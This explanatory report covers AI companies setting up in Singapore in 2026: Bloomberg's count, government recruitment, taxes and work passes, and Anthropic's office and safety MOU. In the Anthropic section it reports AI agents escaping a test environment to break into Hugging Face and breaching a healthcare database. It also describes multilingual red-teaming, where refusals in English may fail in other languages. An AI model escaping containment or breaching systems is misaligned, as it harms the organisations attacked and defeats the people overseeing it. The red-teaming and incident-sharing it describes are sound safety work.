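# AI companies opening offices in Singapore in 2026

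## What the count of more than 40 companies measures

More than 40 artificial intelligence (AI) companies opened an office in Singapore in 2026 or announced that they would, according to data compiled by Bloomberg News and reported on 1 December 2026. Almost half of the companies are American, and most of those chose Singapore for their first office in Asia. The Business Times published Bloomberg's article in Singapore the same day under the title *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong* (2026). About a fifth of the companies come from Europe and far fewer from China, according to *新加坡積極招攬AI公司落戶 在與香港競爭中佔優*, a Chinese-language summary in 信報財經新聞 (the Hong Kong Economic Journal).

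The companies do different things. Anthropic develops the Claude series of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Databricks sells a platform that businesses use to organise data for their AI models. Cursor makes a tool for programmers, Harvey makes one for lawyers, and ElevenLabs generates synthetic speech. The European companies include Mistral AI, a French model developer, and AMI Labs. The Chinese companies include MiroMind, a research lab working on general AI, and PixVerse, which runs a video-generation service.

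Singapore itself has about 6 million people on less than 800 square kilometres of land, as Asia Tech Review noted in *Singapore lands OpenAI, Google and Nvidia*. A home market of that size explains little of the interest. Foreign companies have long used the city as the place for a regional headquarters, an office that runs a company's business across several countries, here usually Southeast Asia or the whole of Asia-Pacific. That role is growing. Headquarters work and professional services made up 62.5 per cent of the business spending that companies committed to in Singapore in 2025, up from 27.2 per cent in 2021, as Leow (2026) reported in *Is Singapore still South-east Asia's headquarters haven?*

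Those figures come from the Economic Development Board (EDB), the government agency that recruits foreign companies. The EDB also republishes many of the companies' press releases, so an account of a new office on its website may be the company's own. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) signs the government's agreements with AI companies. These are often memorandums of understanding (MOUs), signed statements of intended cooperation that normally have no legal force. MDDI signed one with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in May 2026, according to ERP Today's *Singapore's AI Hiring Surge Shows How Vendors Are Building for APAC*.

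### The arithmetic

Bloomberg gives its breakdown in rounded terms, so any company counts derived from it are estimates. "More than 40" presumably means 41 to 49, since a reporter who had counted 50 would have written 50. If we take 42 as a reasonable working figure, "almost half" is about 20 American companies, and a majority of those is at least 11. "About a fifth" is about 8 European companies, which leaves about 14, a third of the total, from everywhere else.

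| Total | American | Americans with first office in Asia (at least) | European | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 13 |
| 42 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 14 |
| 49 | 24 | 13 | 10 | 15 |

The choice of total makes little difference. Going from 42 to 49 adds four American companies, two European companies and one from elsewhere, and the share of "all others" stays between 31 and 33 per cent. The wording leaves more room for variation. If "almost half" of 42 meant 19 American companies, ten first Asian offices would be enough for a majority. If it meant 20, 19 first offices would also be a majority. So at least roughly a quarter of all the companies are American firms that entered Asia through Singapore, and the true share could be much higher.

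The last column is the least informative. It includes the Chinese companies, which may number only three or four if they are far fewer than the eight or so European ones. Another ten or so companies would then come from countries for which Bloomberg gives no breakdown. They could be from Japan, South Korea, India, Israel, Australia or Canada.

Companies' nationalities are also less clear than a percentage suggests. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) describes Plaud, which sells an AI note-taking device, as a San Francisco company. A Reuters analysis by Potkin, Kok and Fu lists Plaud among firms with ties to, or parents in, either China or the United States. It is unclear whether Bloomberg counted Plaud, but a company of this kind could be placed in either group. Moving two such companies from one group to the other could change the Chinese share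 by half while barely affecting the American share.

### What counts as an opening

The total counts an announced office the same as a staffed one. AsiaOne reported in *Anthropic to set up fifth APAC office in Singapore* (2026) that Anthropic said in mid-September it would open in Singapore in October, and that statement was enough under Bloomberg's definition. According to The Business Times, several startup founders left the Formula One race in October with plans for a new office. Their companies would also count if they announced those plans before December, though some of the offices may not open until 2027, or at all.

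A harder problem is that a company opening an office in Singapore may already have staff there. Bloomberg calls the companies newcomers, but Databricks, one of the first four it names, was already in the city. In a press release, Databricks named Singapore its hub for Asia-Pacific and Japan and promised to enlarge its existing workforce there. Orissa International's *Databricks Establishes Singapore as its Asia Pacific Hub* (2024) dates that announcement to September 2024. Two years later, the company had more than 250 employees in the city, according to Young's *Databricks to invest over US$350 million in Singapore, more than double headcount* (2026).

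Databricks moved to bigger premises in Singapore in 2026. It said in September that it would spend more than US$350 million there over three years, raise its local staff to more than 500, and open a regional headquarters of 32,000 square feet. That would quadruple its existing space (Xinhua, *U.S. AI firm Databricks to invest over 350 mln USD in Singapore*, 2026), so the old office was about 8,000 square feet, which is small for 250 people. By early November, a photograph in *Databricks thinks AI discourse around ROI plays into its favour* (Lim, 2026) showed a co-founder speaking at the "official opening of its Singapore office". Someone compiling a list from headlines could easily mistake the opening for the company's arrival in Singapore.

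It is a substantial investment, and there is a case for counting it. But if a larger office qualifies Databricks, other companies that were already in the city should qualify too. OpenAI opened its regional hub in Singapore in November 2024, according to EDB's *Big Tech's global aspirations take root in Asia*, and announced a new lab there in 2026. Plaud hired its first employee in Singapore in 2024, had about 100 by June 2026 and planned to reach 150 by the end of the year, as Ang reported. Bloomberg's examples include neither company, and its published definition does not settle whether expansions count. *Singapore Emerges As Asia's AI Hub As Anthropic And Mistral Expand Operations* (Faridi, 2026), a retelling, describes the 40 companies as coming to "open or expand" offices. Bloomberg did not use that wording, though it fits Databricks better than Bloomberg's own.

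It is safest to treat 40-odd as an upper limit on the number of new arrivals. The true number depends on how many other companies, like Databricks, were counted but aren't new. Harvey looks like a newcomer, since Potkin and colleagues listed it as joining the others in June, but Mistral's status needs closer checking.

Whether a Singapore office counts as a company's "first office in Asia" also depends on timing. Cognition, which makes an AI coding agent, announced its regional headquarters in Singapore in the same month as an expansion into Japan. Japan came first by a few weeks, so Singapore was strictly the second location, although both moves were clearly part of one plan.

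The count is also a gross figure, which adds openings without subtracting departures, and companies did leave Singapore in 2026. Leow reported that the clothing retailer H&M moved its regional headquarters to Kuala Lumpur in May. There is no sign of a similar exodus among AI firms, but calculating a net figure would require checking for departures.

### The kinds of office

Bloomberg counts a two-person sales desk the same as a headquarters with hundreds of staff in its total. The work a company does in Singapore matters more for the economy than its presence there, and the offices fall roughly into four types.

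A sales office finds and supports customers. It can be very small, and many companies open one first. In mid-June 2026, for example, Anthropic was advertising only a handful of jobs in Singapore, almost all of them in sales, according to ERP Today.

Regional headquarters have managers who are responsible for several countries. Cognition's leadership team in Singapore, for example, is to run its growth in Southeast Asia, Australia, India and South Korea. But a regional headquarters can be small. Klaviyo, whose software helps retailers manage their dealings with customers, opened what it calls its Asia headquarters in Singapore with just over 25 staff, out of a regional team of more than 150. The customers can also be far away. Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects data from websites, has its Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore even though 60 per cent of its Asian customers are in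 China and India, as Ang reported.

An applied AI lab adapts existing models to practical uses. OpenAI's new lab, its first outside the United States, is one of these and will work on public services, finance and healthcare, according to EDB's *OpenAI, Nvidia and KPMG among major firms*. Forward-deployed engineers do much of the work in such a lab, combining engineering and consulting as they sit with a customer and build the supplier's AI into the customer's operations.

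A research lab tries to improve the technology itself. Google DeepMind opened one in Singapore in late 2025, and its work includes the core abilities of Google's Gemini models and Asian languages and cultures, according to a round-up by the EDB. Nvidia, the chip designer, chose Singapore in 2026 for a lab that will study AI for robots and more efficient computing.

In practice the types overlap, and companies choose their own labels. A Databricks executive told Young that Singapore was more than a regional sales hub and that some of the company's AI engineering happened there. More than 200 jobs in its enlarged Singapore workforce are to be technical, but these include forward-deployed engineers, whose work begins after a sale. Classifying them as sales or engineering staff is partly subjective.

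### No baseline, and other counts

Bloomberg gives no comparable figure for 2025 or for cities such as Tokyo, Sydney or Hong Kong. Its count therefore doesn't show whether openings in Singapore increased from the previous year, or whether another Asian city had more.

According to an EDB list of recent AI centres, Microsoft opened a research lab in Singapore in July 2025, and Alibaba Cloud opened an innovation hub there the same month. DeepMind's lab followed. So large, established companies were already setting up AI teams in Singapore before the period that Bloomberg counted. But the list cannot serve as a baseline for that count because it does not cover small startups, which make up much of the 2026 wave.

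Other organisations have counted AI companies in Singapore, and their totals run from 30 to 235. Most of the spread comes from definitions.

The most useful of these counts is a tracker by the news site Tech in Asia, which ERP Today described in June 2026. Tech in Asia took the world's 250 most valuable AI companies from Tracxn, a business database, checked each one's careers page for jobs in Singapore, and found that 30 were hiring there. The count includes any of these companies with vacancies at the time, even those already established in the city, such as OpenAI, which had been there since 2024. It leaves out startups outside the top 250.

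Its advantage is that it shows what kinds of jobs the companies were hiring for. Of roughly 208 openings, 91 were in sales and other customer-facing work, 47 in engineering and infrastructure, and nine, or about 4 per cent, in research and machine learning. A few companies had most of the openings. OpenAI had 37, Plaud 26, the driverless-car company Motional 16, ElevenLabs 15, and Mistral and the market-research platform AlphaSense 14 each. Those six had 122 in total, leaving about 86 for the other 24 companies, or between three and four each on average. Vacancies are a poor guide to the size of an office, since a large team may be hiring nobody. Still, the listings suggest that many of the AI companies in Singapore were adding a few people at a time, mostly in sales, at least in the middle of the year.

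Job boards give larger numbers than Bloomberg's 40 because they define "AI company" more loosely. Fast AI Jobs' *AI Startup Jobs in Singapore* (2026) listed 84 companies with 511 openings at the end of October. The top recruiter was Airwallex, a payments company, and financial technology had the largest share of the jobs. Built In Singapore's directory, *Top Singapore Artificial Intelligence Companies*, has 235 entries, including Datadog, which sells tools for monitoring and securing computer systems. By that standard, almost any software company with an AI feature would qualify.

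The government prefers to count AI Centres of Excellence, which are teams that companies set up in Singapore, often with official support, to develop or apply AI. More than 60 firms have one, according to ERP Today, and *Singapore AI Trends in 2026*, by the hiring company Second Talent, puts the number of centres above 70. Their owners include the insurer Prudential, the accounting firm KPMG and the ride-hailing company Grab. None of these is an AI company by Bloomberg's definition, and Grab is based in Singapore. EDB's *The latest in Singapore's AI scene that businesses should know* (2026), which lists centres, hubs and labs that opened between April and June, includes both Nvidia and Sea, the Singaporean group behind the shopping site Shopee. The number of centres can rise without any new company coming to Singapore, for example when a bank or an insurer sets up a team to apply AI in an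 office it has occupied for decades.

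## How the Singapore government recruits AI companies

Singapore starts recruiting AI companies well before they have staff there. Its officials use the same method they used for banks, chipmakers and biotech companies, according to The Business Times. They build relationships with the biggest AI labs overseas, and when a company decides to come, an official helps it find its way around the country. The Economic Development Board (EDB) leads the recruiting. Technology companies also deal with Digital Industry Singapore (DISG), an office EDB runs with two other agencies.

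### From first contact to an open office

The government makes some of its contacts with AI companies through Singaporeans who already work in the industry. In July 2023, 27 AI professionals with ties to Singapore flew home to advise on the country's AI plans. Their network, RAISE.SG, now has more than 200 members, many of them at leading AI companies, according to the *NAIS update*, the government's revised national AI strategy of May 2026. The government is counting on these members to speak up for Singapore inside the organisations they work for. In April 2026 the network met in Santa Cruz, California, where more than 100 professionals and 14 organisations discussed opportunities in Singapore.

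The state is also an investor in at least one AI lab. GIC, a Singapore sovereign wealth fund, led Anthropic's US$30 billion fundraising, as Potkin and colleagues reported. The investment presumably gives Singapore access to Anthropic's management, but GIC invests for financial returns, and nobody has shown that it asked for an office when it invested.

DISG also pursues smaller companies. Its executive director, Philbert Gomez, described them in The Star's *Govt courts mid-cap tech firms to anchor AI growth* (2025) as mid-sized technology firms, with annual revenue of perhaps S$260 million (US$200 million), that want a base for entering new markets. EDB also recruits founders who don't yet have a company to move. Ventures in its Global Founder Programme have raised more than S$2.6 billion, according to Singapore Business Review's *EDB Founder Programme-backed ventures raise over $2.6b* (2026).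 Part of the pitch is Singapore's location. EDB's *An Access Point to the Rest of Asia*, an account of a dinner with technology executives, notes that the rest of Southeast Asia is within a four-hour flight and the rest of Asia-Pacific within seven hours.

Once a company has decided to open an office in Singapore, the paperwork is quick. *US-based AI prediction 'unicorn' opens Singapore office to target regional customers* (Leow, 2026) reports that Aaru, an American startup that simulates survey respondents with AI, registered a Singapore subsidiary in mid-September 2026 with US$500,000 of capital. Its registered address was in a building that typically houses virtual offices. In mid-October, the company was already hiring while it finished preparing its actual office, a shophouse in the business district.

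AI companies sign cooperation agreements with the government after they set up in Singapore, and some may never sign one. OpenAI had been there for about 18 months when it signed a memorandum of understanding in May 2026. Newcomers without an agreement can join the local AI community through Lorong AI, a government-backed co-working space that hosted more than 150 events in its first year. The government is now expanding on Lorong AI with Kampong AI, an AI park in the One-North research district where founders and researchers can live and work.

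### The Formula One weekend

In October 2026 officials took several of these steps within a few days, when business leaders were already coming to Singapore. The Singapore Tourism Board's *Grand Prix™ Season Singapore 2026 counts down to race weekend* (2026) describes a festival season from 2 to 11 October that ended with the Singapore Grand Prix. AsiaOne's *Smoky Singapore gears up to talk money ahead of F1* (2026) listed the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, and the investor Ray Dalio among those expected at a series of finance conferences that week.

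Officials used the crowd at the races to court a group of AI startup founders. The founders dined together, spoke on panels at side events and met senior business people between races, according to The Business Times. Several left with plans to open an office in Singapore.

It is harder to establish which offices resulted from the race weekend. Two openings that became public around that time did not. PhysicsX, a London company whose AI models replace slow engineering simulations, launched its Asia-Pacific hub on 8 October, three days before the season closed, so it must have decided to come much earlier. Its chief executive, Jacomo Corbo, was once a race strategist for the Renault team, but he told Subhani (2026), in *AI scale-up PhysicsX comes to Singapore with ambition to accelerate industrial innovation*, that the company chose Singapore because many of its customers and partners were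 already there. Singapore produces a tenth of the world's chips and a fifth of its chipmaking equipment. PhysicsX plans to have 100 staff in the city within three years. The other company, Aaru, had registered its subsidiary about three weeks before the race.

The Singapore Grand Prix probably helps recruitment by giving undecided founders a reason to visit and giving companies that have already decided a good week for a launch. A founder's plan after a few dinners is weak evidence of either effect, since it doesn't commit the company to anything. Leases and hires in 2027 would be better evidence.

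### The national strategy and its money

The government published its second National AI Strategy in December 2023 and updated it on 20 May 2026. The update sets ten priorities, and a National AI Council chaired by Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has directed the work since February, according to MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026). Most of the priorities concern how Singapore's own companies, workers and ministries use AI. Foreign AI companies take part mainly as suppliers and research partners.

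The government's most direct effort to attract AI companies is a set of national AI Missions in advanced manufacturing, financial services, healthcare and connectivity (transport and logistics). These four sectors produced about 40 per cent of Singapore's GDP in 2025. In each sector, the government intends to set out problems precise enough to attract the world's leading AI companies, such as how to handle denser air traffic with limited space and staff, which in effect offers those companies customers. It also aims to create more customers among small businesses by helping 10,000 local firms over three years to move from experimenting with AI to using it in their operations, according to an article republished by EDB.

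The best-known sum in the strategy is more than S$1 billion for 2025 to 2030, or roughly S$170 million to S$200 million a year. It pays for public AI research, including new centres in public institutes, and for scholarships and training more AI engineers. Foreign companies benefit as employers and research partners, but the money is not intended to bring them to Singapore. Other published sums also go mostly to local users and public research.

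| Programme | Published amount | Main recipients | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI R&D Plan | More than S$1 billion | Public research institutes, researchers and students | 2025 to 2030 |
| Enterprise Compute Initiative | S$150 million | Singapore-based companies, as cloud credits, AI tools and advice | Launched in 2025 |
| MARVEL-AI | S$150 million | A public programme that uses AI to discover new materials | Announced in October 2026 |

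The Singapore government runs the compute scheme with Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, so some of that money presumably reaches foreign suppliers. bangkokbiznews' *‘สิงคโปร์’ เปิด ‘SWITCH 2026’ โชว์ศักยภาพศูนย์กลางนวัตกรรม-เอไอระดับโลก* (2026) reported the MARVEL-AI figure from an innovation conference in Singapore in late October.

Singapore can also offer exemptions from its rules. In the Punggol Digital District, a business and university area, companies will be able to test delivery, cleaning and security robots in public spaces under a precinct-wide exemption. IMDA's *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026) says the testbed will open later in the year. The arrangement costs the state little, and a robotics company would struggle to get the same elsewhere.

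### Tax incentives and the 15 per cent minimum

Singapore taxes company profits at 17 per cent and offers two kinds of tax incentive. Any company that meets the published conditions can claim the first kind. Under the Enterprise Innovation Scheme, for example, a company can deduct four times the first S$400,000 it spends each year on registering patents and other intellectual property, for the tax years 2024 to 2028. Milli Chronicle (2026) lists tax benefits for registering intellectual property among Singapore's attractions for AI companies, probably referring to schemes of this sort.

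Companies have to negotiate for some tax incentives with the Economic Development Board (EDB). The Development and Expansion Incentive, which many regional headquarters use, lowers the tax on qualifying income to 5, 10 or 15 per cent. A similar incentive covers income from intellectual property that a company develops through its own research. The rates are public, as is the general condition that the company must bring substantial spending and skilled jobs to Singapore. The rate a particular company obtained and what it promised in return are normally confidential.

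An international agreement has made these low rates less valuable. Since January 2025 Singapore has charged a top-up tax on multinational groups whose effective rate in the country is below 15 per cent and whose annual revenue was at least €750 million in two of the previous four years. If such a group earns S$100 million in Singapore and has negotiated a 5 per cent rate, it pays S$5 million in ordinary tax and a top-up of about S$10 million, ignoring an allowance for payroll and buildings. Its total rate is then about two percentage points below the standard 17 per cent, instead of 12.

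Singapore announced the Refundable Investment Credit in 2024 in response to the 15 per cent global minimum tax. The credit covers up to half of a company's approved spending on things such as research or headquarters work, and the state pays out any unused part in cash within four years. Because of this cash refund, the international rules treat the credit as income. If a group with S$100 million in profit pays the full 17 per cent and receives a S$10 million credit, its effective rate is 17 divided by 110, or 15.5 per cent. That is above the minimum, so it owes no top-up tax, and its net cost after the credit is S$7 million. With a negotiated 5 per cent rate, it would pay S$15 million, including the top-up.

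Google and Nvidia are far above the revenue threshold. The mid-sized firms that DISG described have revenue of about S$260 million, about a quarter of the threshold, so EDB can still offer them the old low rates in full. Neither rate matters much to many startups, because they have no profits to tax. A credit that the state pays out in cash could be worth more to them, but they must spend money on the project first, and EDB must approve it.

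Little is public about what AI companies have received from the government. The official announcements of the OpenAI and Google agreements mention no grant or tax concession to either company, though undisclosed awards are possible. The one large sum, more than S$300 million, is what OpenAI has committed to spend in Singapore. Disclosed awards to foreign startups can be small. Miraqules, an Indian biotech company that won a startup contest at the October conference, received a S$400,000 grant and free laboratory space, according to bangkokbiznews.

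### Work passes for specialists

A company that brings in foreign engineers usually needs an Employment Pass for each of them. Since January 2025 the pass has required a salary of at least S$5,600 a month, with higher minimums for older applicants and in finance. Most applicants must also score 40 points in a test called COMPASS. Points depend on the applicant's salary and qualifications, and on the employer's mix of nationalities and share of local staff. Applicants in occupations with a shortage, including AI engineers, can earn bonus points.

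The test is easier for new arrivals because an employer with fewer than 25 professional staff automatically gets ten points for each of the two criteria that concern its workforce. A small AI office therefore starts with half of the points it needs. As the office grows, its own hiring record begins to count, and a company that filled its first jobs entirely with people from San Francisco could then find further passes harder to obtain.

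Applicants with a fixed salary of at least S$22,500 a month are exempt from the test, and those who earn S$30,000 a month can apply for a five-year pass that isn't tied to one employer. Ang reported that Chinese technology companies were offering holders of AI doctorates in Singapore between US$150,000 and US$273,000 a year, or roughly S$16,000 to S$29,000 a month. If the whole package was fixed salary, the test would apply at the bottom of that range but not at the top.

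American policy has made these passes more attractive. Changes to the H-1B visa, the main route for skilled foreign workers into the United States, have made it harder for companies to bring international teams together there, according to Milli Chronicle. An engineer who cannot get an H-1B may be able to work for the same company in Singapore. Milli Chronicle also lists fast-track visas among Singapore's incentives.

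### The partnership with Google

On 20 May 2026, the day of the strategy update, MDDI and Google announced a National AI Partnership. Google had opened an office in Singapore in 2007, and the new MOU builds on an AI agreement it signed with the government in 2022. Between the two agreements, Google and government agencies launched joint projects to spread AI use, support startups and train specialists, as described in TechNode Global's *MCI, DISG, SNG, EnterpriseSG, and Google Cloud unveil new initiatives* (2024).

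The new agreement covers health research, education, business and safety. Google DeepMind will train local researchers to use AI agents for science, and the education ministry will work with Google on AI for teaching. Google has also expanded its team of forward-deployed engineers for companies in Singapore. Some plans are tentative. MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026) says only that DeepMind "is exploring a collaboration" with public hospital groups on AI that assists doctors. Work on safety is further along. Google and three government agencies have already tested how AI agents behave when they operate a computer and published their findings.

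The announcement includes no sum of money or hiring target. Google benefits because schools, researchers and public agencies become regular users of its products, and because it can cite a government known for caution as a reference for other customers. For Singapore, the agreement is a way to get more out of a company it recruited almost two decades ago, so it is not evidence of new companies arriving.

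### The government's case, and the costs

Prime Minister Wong made the general case for Singapore at a policy conference in July 2025. He said some people call the country boring, but "we are stable, we are predictable. We are reliable and we are trusted", and other countries would dearly like to have those qualities. Deep Thomas, JPMorgan's chief data and analytics officer for Asia-Pacific, told Bloomberg that the bank invests heavily in Singapore because of its well-developed ecosystem. According to 信報財經新聞, Thomas expects the next wave of AI to be about using models safely and at scale in tightly regulated industries such as finance, and thinks Singapore's long practice of balancing innovation with regulation is an advantage there.

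The government has preferred to begin with voluntary guidelines on AI, but its strategy update commits it to assessing whether Singapore needs a general AI law. A company that opens an office in 2026 therefore cannot know what rules will apply in 2030. Singapore also has no control over American and Chinese restrictions on technology, and Potkin and colleagues pointed out that its appeal to companies from both countries could lead to new restrictions.

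Singapore's small home market is also a limit. Only 14.5 per cent of small and medium-sized firms there used AI in 2024, against 62.5 per cent of larger ones, according to the strategy update. Those shares have surely risen since, but a company that sells AI to businesses will still run out of large local customers fairly soon, so most of its growth has to come from abroad.

Specialists are also scarce. The government wants to triple the number of AI practitioners to 15,000 over five years. Plaud's chief executive, Nathan Xu, told Ang that hiring the best engineers was the company's biggest difficulty, and praised Singapore's universities. But every new lab recruits from the same few graduating classes, and the salaries Chinese companies offer suggest that the competition is already expensive.

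Office rents matter relatively little. Prime offices in the business district cost roughly S$12 per square foot a month. At that price, the new 32,000-square-foot Databricks headquarters would cost about S$4.6 million a year, or around 3 per cent of what the company plans to spend in Singapore over three years. Rent would matter more to a startup with five salespeople, but it could take desks in a shared office.

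Factories need far more space and labour than AI offices do. Leow reported in November that the bread maker Gardenia had moved its Singapore bakery operations to Malaysia in mid-2026, and that the brewer Heineken had shifted large-scale production to Malaysia and Vietnam. General manufacturing's share of the business spending companies committed to in Singapore fell from 2.1 per cent in 2021 to 0.1 per cent in 2025.

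The 2023 strategy promised to allocate data centres enough power and carbon budget, according to a summary republished by EDB. The 2026 update, however, says that land, energy and climate commitments will make it difficult to host sufficient computing capacity. To build a data centre, operators must either apply for capacity in a competitive round, which was still under way in May, or make a case under a separate scheme for companies that offer something unusual. These limits have not stopped the largest firms from investing. Amazon Web Services is due to put S$23.5 billion into cloud infrastructure and its other business in the country by 2028, according to the Singapore government.

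This makes little difference to most of the new offices, since their staff can use models that run in another country. It matters to companies that want to train a large model in Singapore and to customers whose data must stay there. The national supercomputer ASPIRE 2A+, which serves public research, has 320 Nvidia H100 chips, while developers of frontier models use hundreds of thousands.

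## Anthropic's office and its safety agreement with the government

Anthropic's plans for Singapore first appeared in its job advertisements. Koh reported in *Anthropic looks to set up shop in Singapore* (2026) that the company's careers page listed four positions in the city on 4 June 2026, and that the company declined to comment on whether it would open an office. *Anthropic is missing out on Asia*, published by Asia Tech Review the same week, argued that the company had "completely missed" the government's AI push, which had already drawn OpenAI, Google and Nvidia.

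The company announced the office on 16 September and opened it on 14 October in Raffles Place, in the business district. It held the launch during Singapore International Cyber Week, an annual cybersecurity conference, and signed an MOU with MDDI the same day.

Singapore is Anthropic's fifth office in Asia-Pacific, after Tokyo, Bengaluru, Seoul and Sydney, and its first in Southeast Asia, as Ang noted in *Anthropic will open its Singapore office in October* (2026). Anthropic is one of Bloomberg's American companies but, unlike some of them, it did not enter Asia through Singapore. The order of the five offices depends on what counts as an opening. In March, w.media's *Anthropic opens Sydney office as it explores AI infrastructure expansion* (2026) listed Seoul among the company's existing sites, but Anthropic did not celebrate that office's opening until mid-June.

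### The staff

Anthropic advertised four jobs in early June, none of them in sales. Two were for product support specialists, and one was for a head of accounting for Asia-Pacific, who would report to Dublin and build a finance team across several countries. The fourth was for an economist with a doctorate, who would work with governments and academics to measure how AI affects the economy. That job paid between S$307,200 and S$331,200 a year including commissions, or about S$25,600 to S$27,600 a month. If nearly all of that is fixed salary, a foreign economist would be exempt from the COMPASS points test.

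By mid-June the mix had changed, and most of the vacancies were in sales, according to ERP Today. In September there were nine vacancies, ranging from sales and marketing to applied AI. Koh reported in *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety* (2026) that there were 12 on the opening day, in sales, marketing, recruitment and finance. Anthropic would not disclose how many people it plans to employ in Singapore. Floor space would be a poor guide to that number, since Anthropic asked in its June advertisements for staff to be in an office only a quarter of the time. The recruitment jobs suggest that the company expects to keep hiring.

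Dale Finlay runs the office as general manager for ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries. According to Ang, Finlay came from OpenAI after only six months as its head of sales strategy in the region. The Tokyo and Seoul offices have their own heads, so Singapore is a headquarters for Southeast Asia, though a few functions, such as accounting, may serve all of Asia-Pacific.

Anthropic has no plans for a research operation in Singapore for now, Young and Yeo reported in *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety pact* (2026). The closest thing to a research job there is the economist's, which concerns how AI is used rather than how models are built. In the terms used earlier, the office is a sales office and a regional headquarters.

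### What the memorandum covers

The agreement's main technical subject is model evaluation. Evaluators give a model tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, to find out what it can do and whether it behaves safely while doing it. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the MOU, told the launch audience that nobody knows exactly what a newly trained model can do. Anthropic is to hold technical exchanges on evaluation with Singapore's AI safety, security and assurance institutions.

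Those exchanges also cover testing standards. The same model can do much better on a test if the evaluators give it more time, more attempts or better software tools, so two laboratories that test it differently may disagree about how dangerous it is. Agreed methods would make their results comparable.

The agreement covers incident response, an issue raised by two recent breaches involving OpenAI's agents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian healthcare database in June, but the public learned of it only in September, when Australia's prime minister revealed it. K. Shanmugam, a senior minister in Singapore, has since called on AI developers to share information about such incidents promptly. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of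 policy for Asia-Pacific, promised to do so "as quickly as we responsibly can". The commitment is useful, but Anthropic decides what is responsible, and neither side has announced a deadline.

The MOU also covers economic research. Telecompaper's *Anthropic opens Singapore office and agrees AI cooperation with govt* lists joint work on how people adopt AI and its effects. Anthropic has offered data from its Economic Index, a regular study of how people in different countries use Claude. The government could learn from it which tasks Singaporeans use AI for, and perhaps which occupations will change first. But the data cover only Claude users, who may not resemble the workforce as a whole.

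The remaining items concern AI adoption by businesses and the public sector. Anthropic wants to work with small and medium-sized firms and to support the training of public officers. The government's strategy calls for more firms to use AI, which also serves Anthropic's commercial interest in selling it.

Constantin pointed out in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (2026) that neither the office nor the agreement came with a sum of money. OpenAI, by contrast, had pledged more than S$300 million in May.

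### No early access to models

Singapore does not get priority access to Anthropic's frontier models before their commercial release. Sellitto confirmed this at the launch and said the MOU does cover testing and evaluation, according to Young and Yeo. Organisations in any country, including Singapore, can apply to the company's verification programme for cybersecurity work.

The events of the spring show why a government might want more. In April Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview model, which could find and exploit software flaws by itself, too dangerous to release publicly and shared it with about 50 technology firms. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, called in the heads of major financial institutions to discuss the threat, as Koh reported in June. On 12 June the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, signed an MOU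 with Microsoft to explore ways of getting access to frontier models for safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026). This suggests that the government did not already have such access.

Testing a model after its release still lets evaluators warn local users about weaknesses and lets the developer fix some of them. But the results come too late to delay the release, and criminals may already have the model.

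The European Union's AI Office has the legal power to demand documents from developers and request access to their models, yet it has struggled to get that access, including to Mythos, according to Constantin. Singapore's agreement relies on goodwill. There is also a dispute over what outside evaluators may publish. Anthropic does sometimes choose to give outsiders broad access. A team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, is getting "employee-like access" to the company, but nothing comparable has been announced for Singapore.

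### Red-teaming and the AI Safety Institute

Anthropic has worked with Singapore institutions on safety since 2023, well before it had an office there. One of their projects was a red-teaming exercise, in which testers tried to make Anthropic's models produce harmful or false output in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, the country's four official languages.

The choice of languages matters because developers have far more English text than Tamil or Malay text for training models and checking their behaviour. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer the same one in another language. Testers also need local knowledge to recognise problems such as an insult to a religious group that a translation would miss. Singapore can offer developers this expertise in one small place, and the expertise is probably a better reason for Anthropic to cooperate than the size of the market.

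In the week of the launch, Anthropic also held a session with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a centre at Nanyang Technological University that studies how to test AI and make it safer. The session trained experts from government and civil society to evaluate models and assess their risks. It is awkward for a developer to teach people how to assess its products. Still, few people outside the leading companies have much experience with frontier models, so a small institute would be foolish to refuse the help. The institute would do well to invite Anthropic's competitors and critics too.

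### The agreements in other countries

Anthropic has signed similar agreements elsewhere in Asia-Pacific, often around the time it opens an office. It signed a memorandum of cooperation with the Japan AI Safety Institute in Tokyo, where it has its first office in the region. It signed an agreement with the science ministry in Seoul, according to Anthropic (2026), and also has a memorandum of understanding with the Australian government.

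| Country | Signed with | Work on testing | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Evaluation methods | Monitoring trends in AI |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | Safety of models in Korean, with the Korea AI Safety Institute | Information on AI-enabled cyber threats; public-sector adoption |
| Australia | Australian government | Joint safety and security evaluations | Findings on new capabilities and risks; Economic Index data |
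| Singapore | MDDI | Exchanges on evaluation and testing standards | Incident response; Economic Index data; skills; adoption by firms and agencies |

The Japanese agreement is the narrowest, and Anthropic made it directly with the people who do the testing. South Korea's agreement is more concrete than Singapore's about what the evaluators will examine, though Singapore has already done its own multilingual testing. Singapore's agreement covers the most subjects, but it has no budget or timetable, and it is easier to agree on many subjects without them.

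Australia's agreement is a more telling comparison because its terms include joint evaluations. Anthropic likened those terms to its arrangements with the safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Japan, where it said early access had helped governments form an independent view of the technology. If "early access" there means access before release, Singapore has a weaker position than those three countries. The American and British institutes also published a joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024. A similar evaluation by Singapore's institute would be the best sign that the MOU has led to real work.

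### Frontier models "on soil"

At the launch, Mann said Anthropic was working as fast as it could to bring its frontier models "on soil" in Singapore, meaning onto servers inside the country, but he gave no date.

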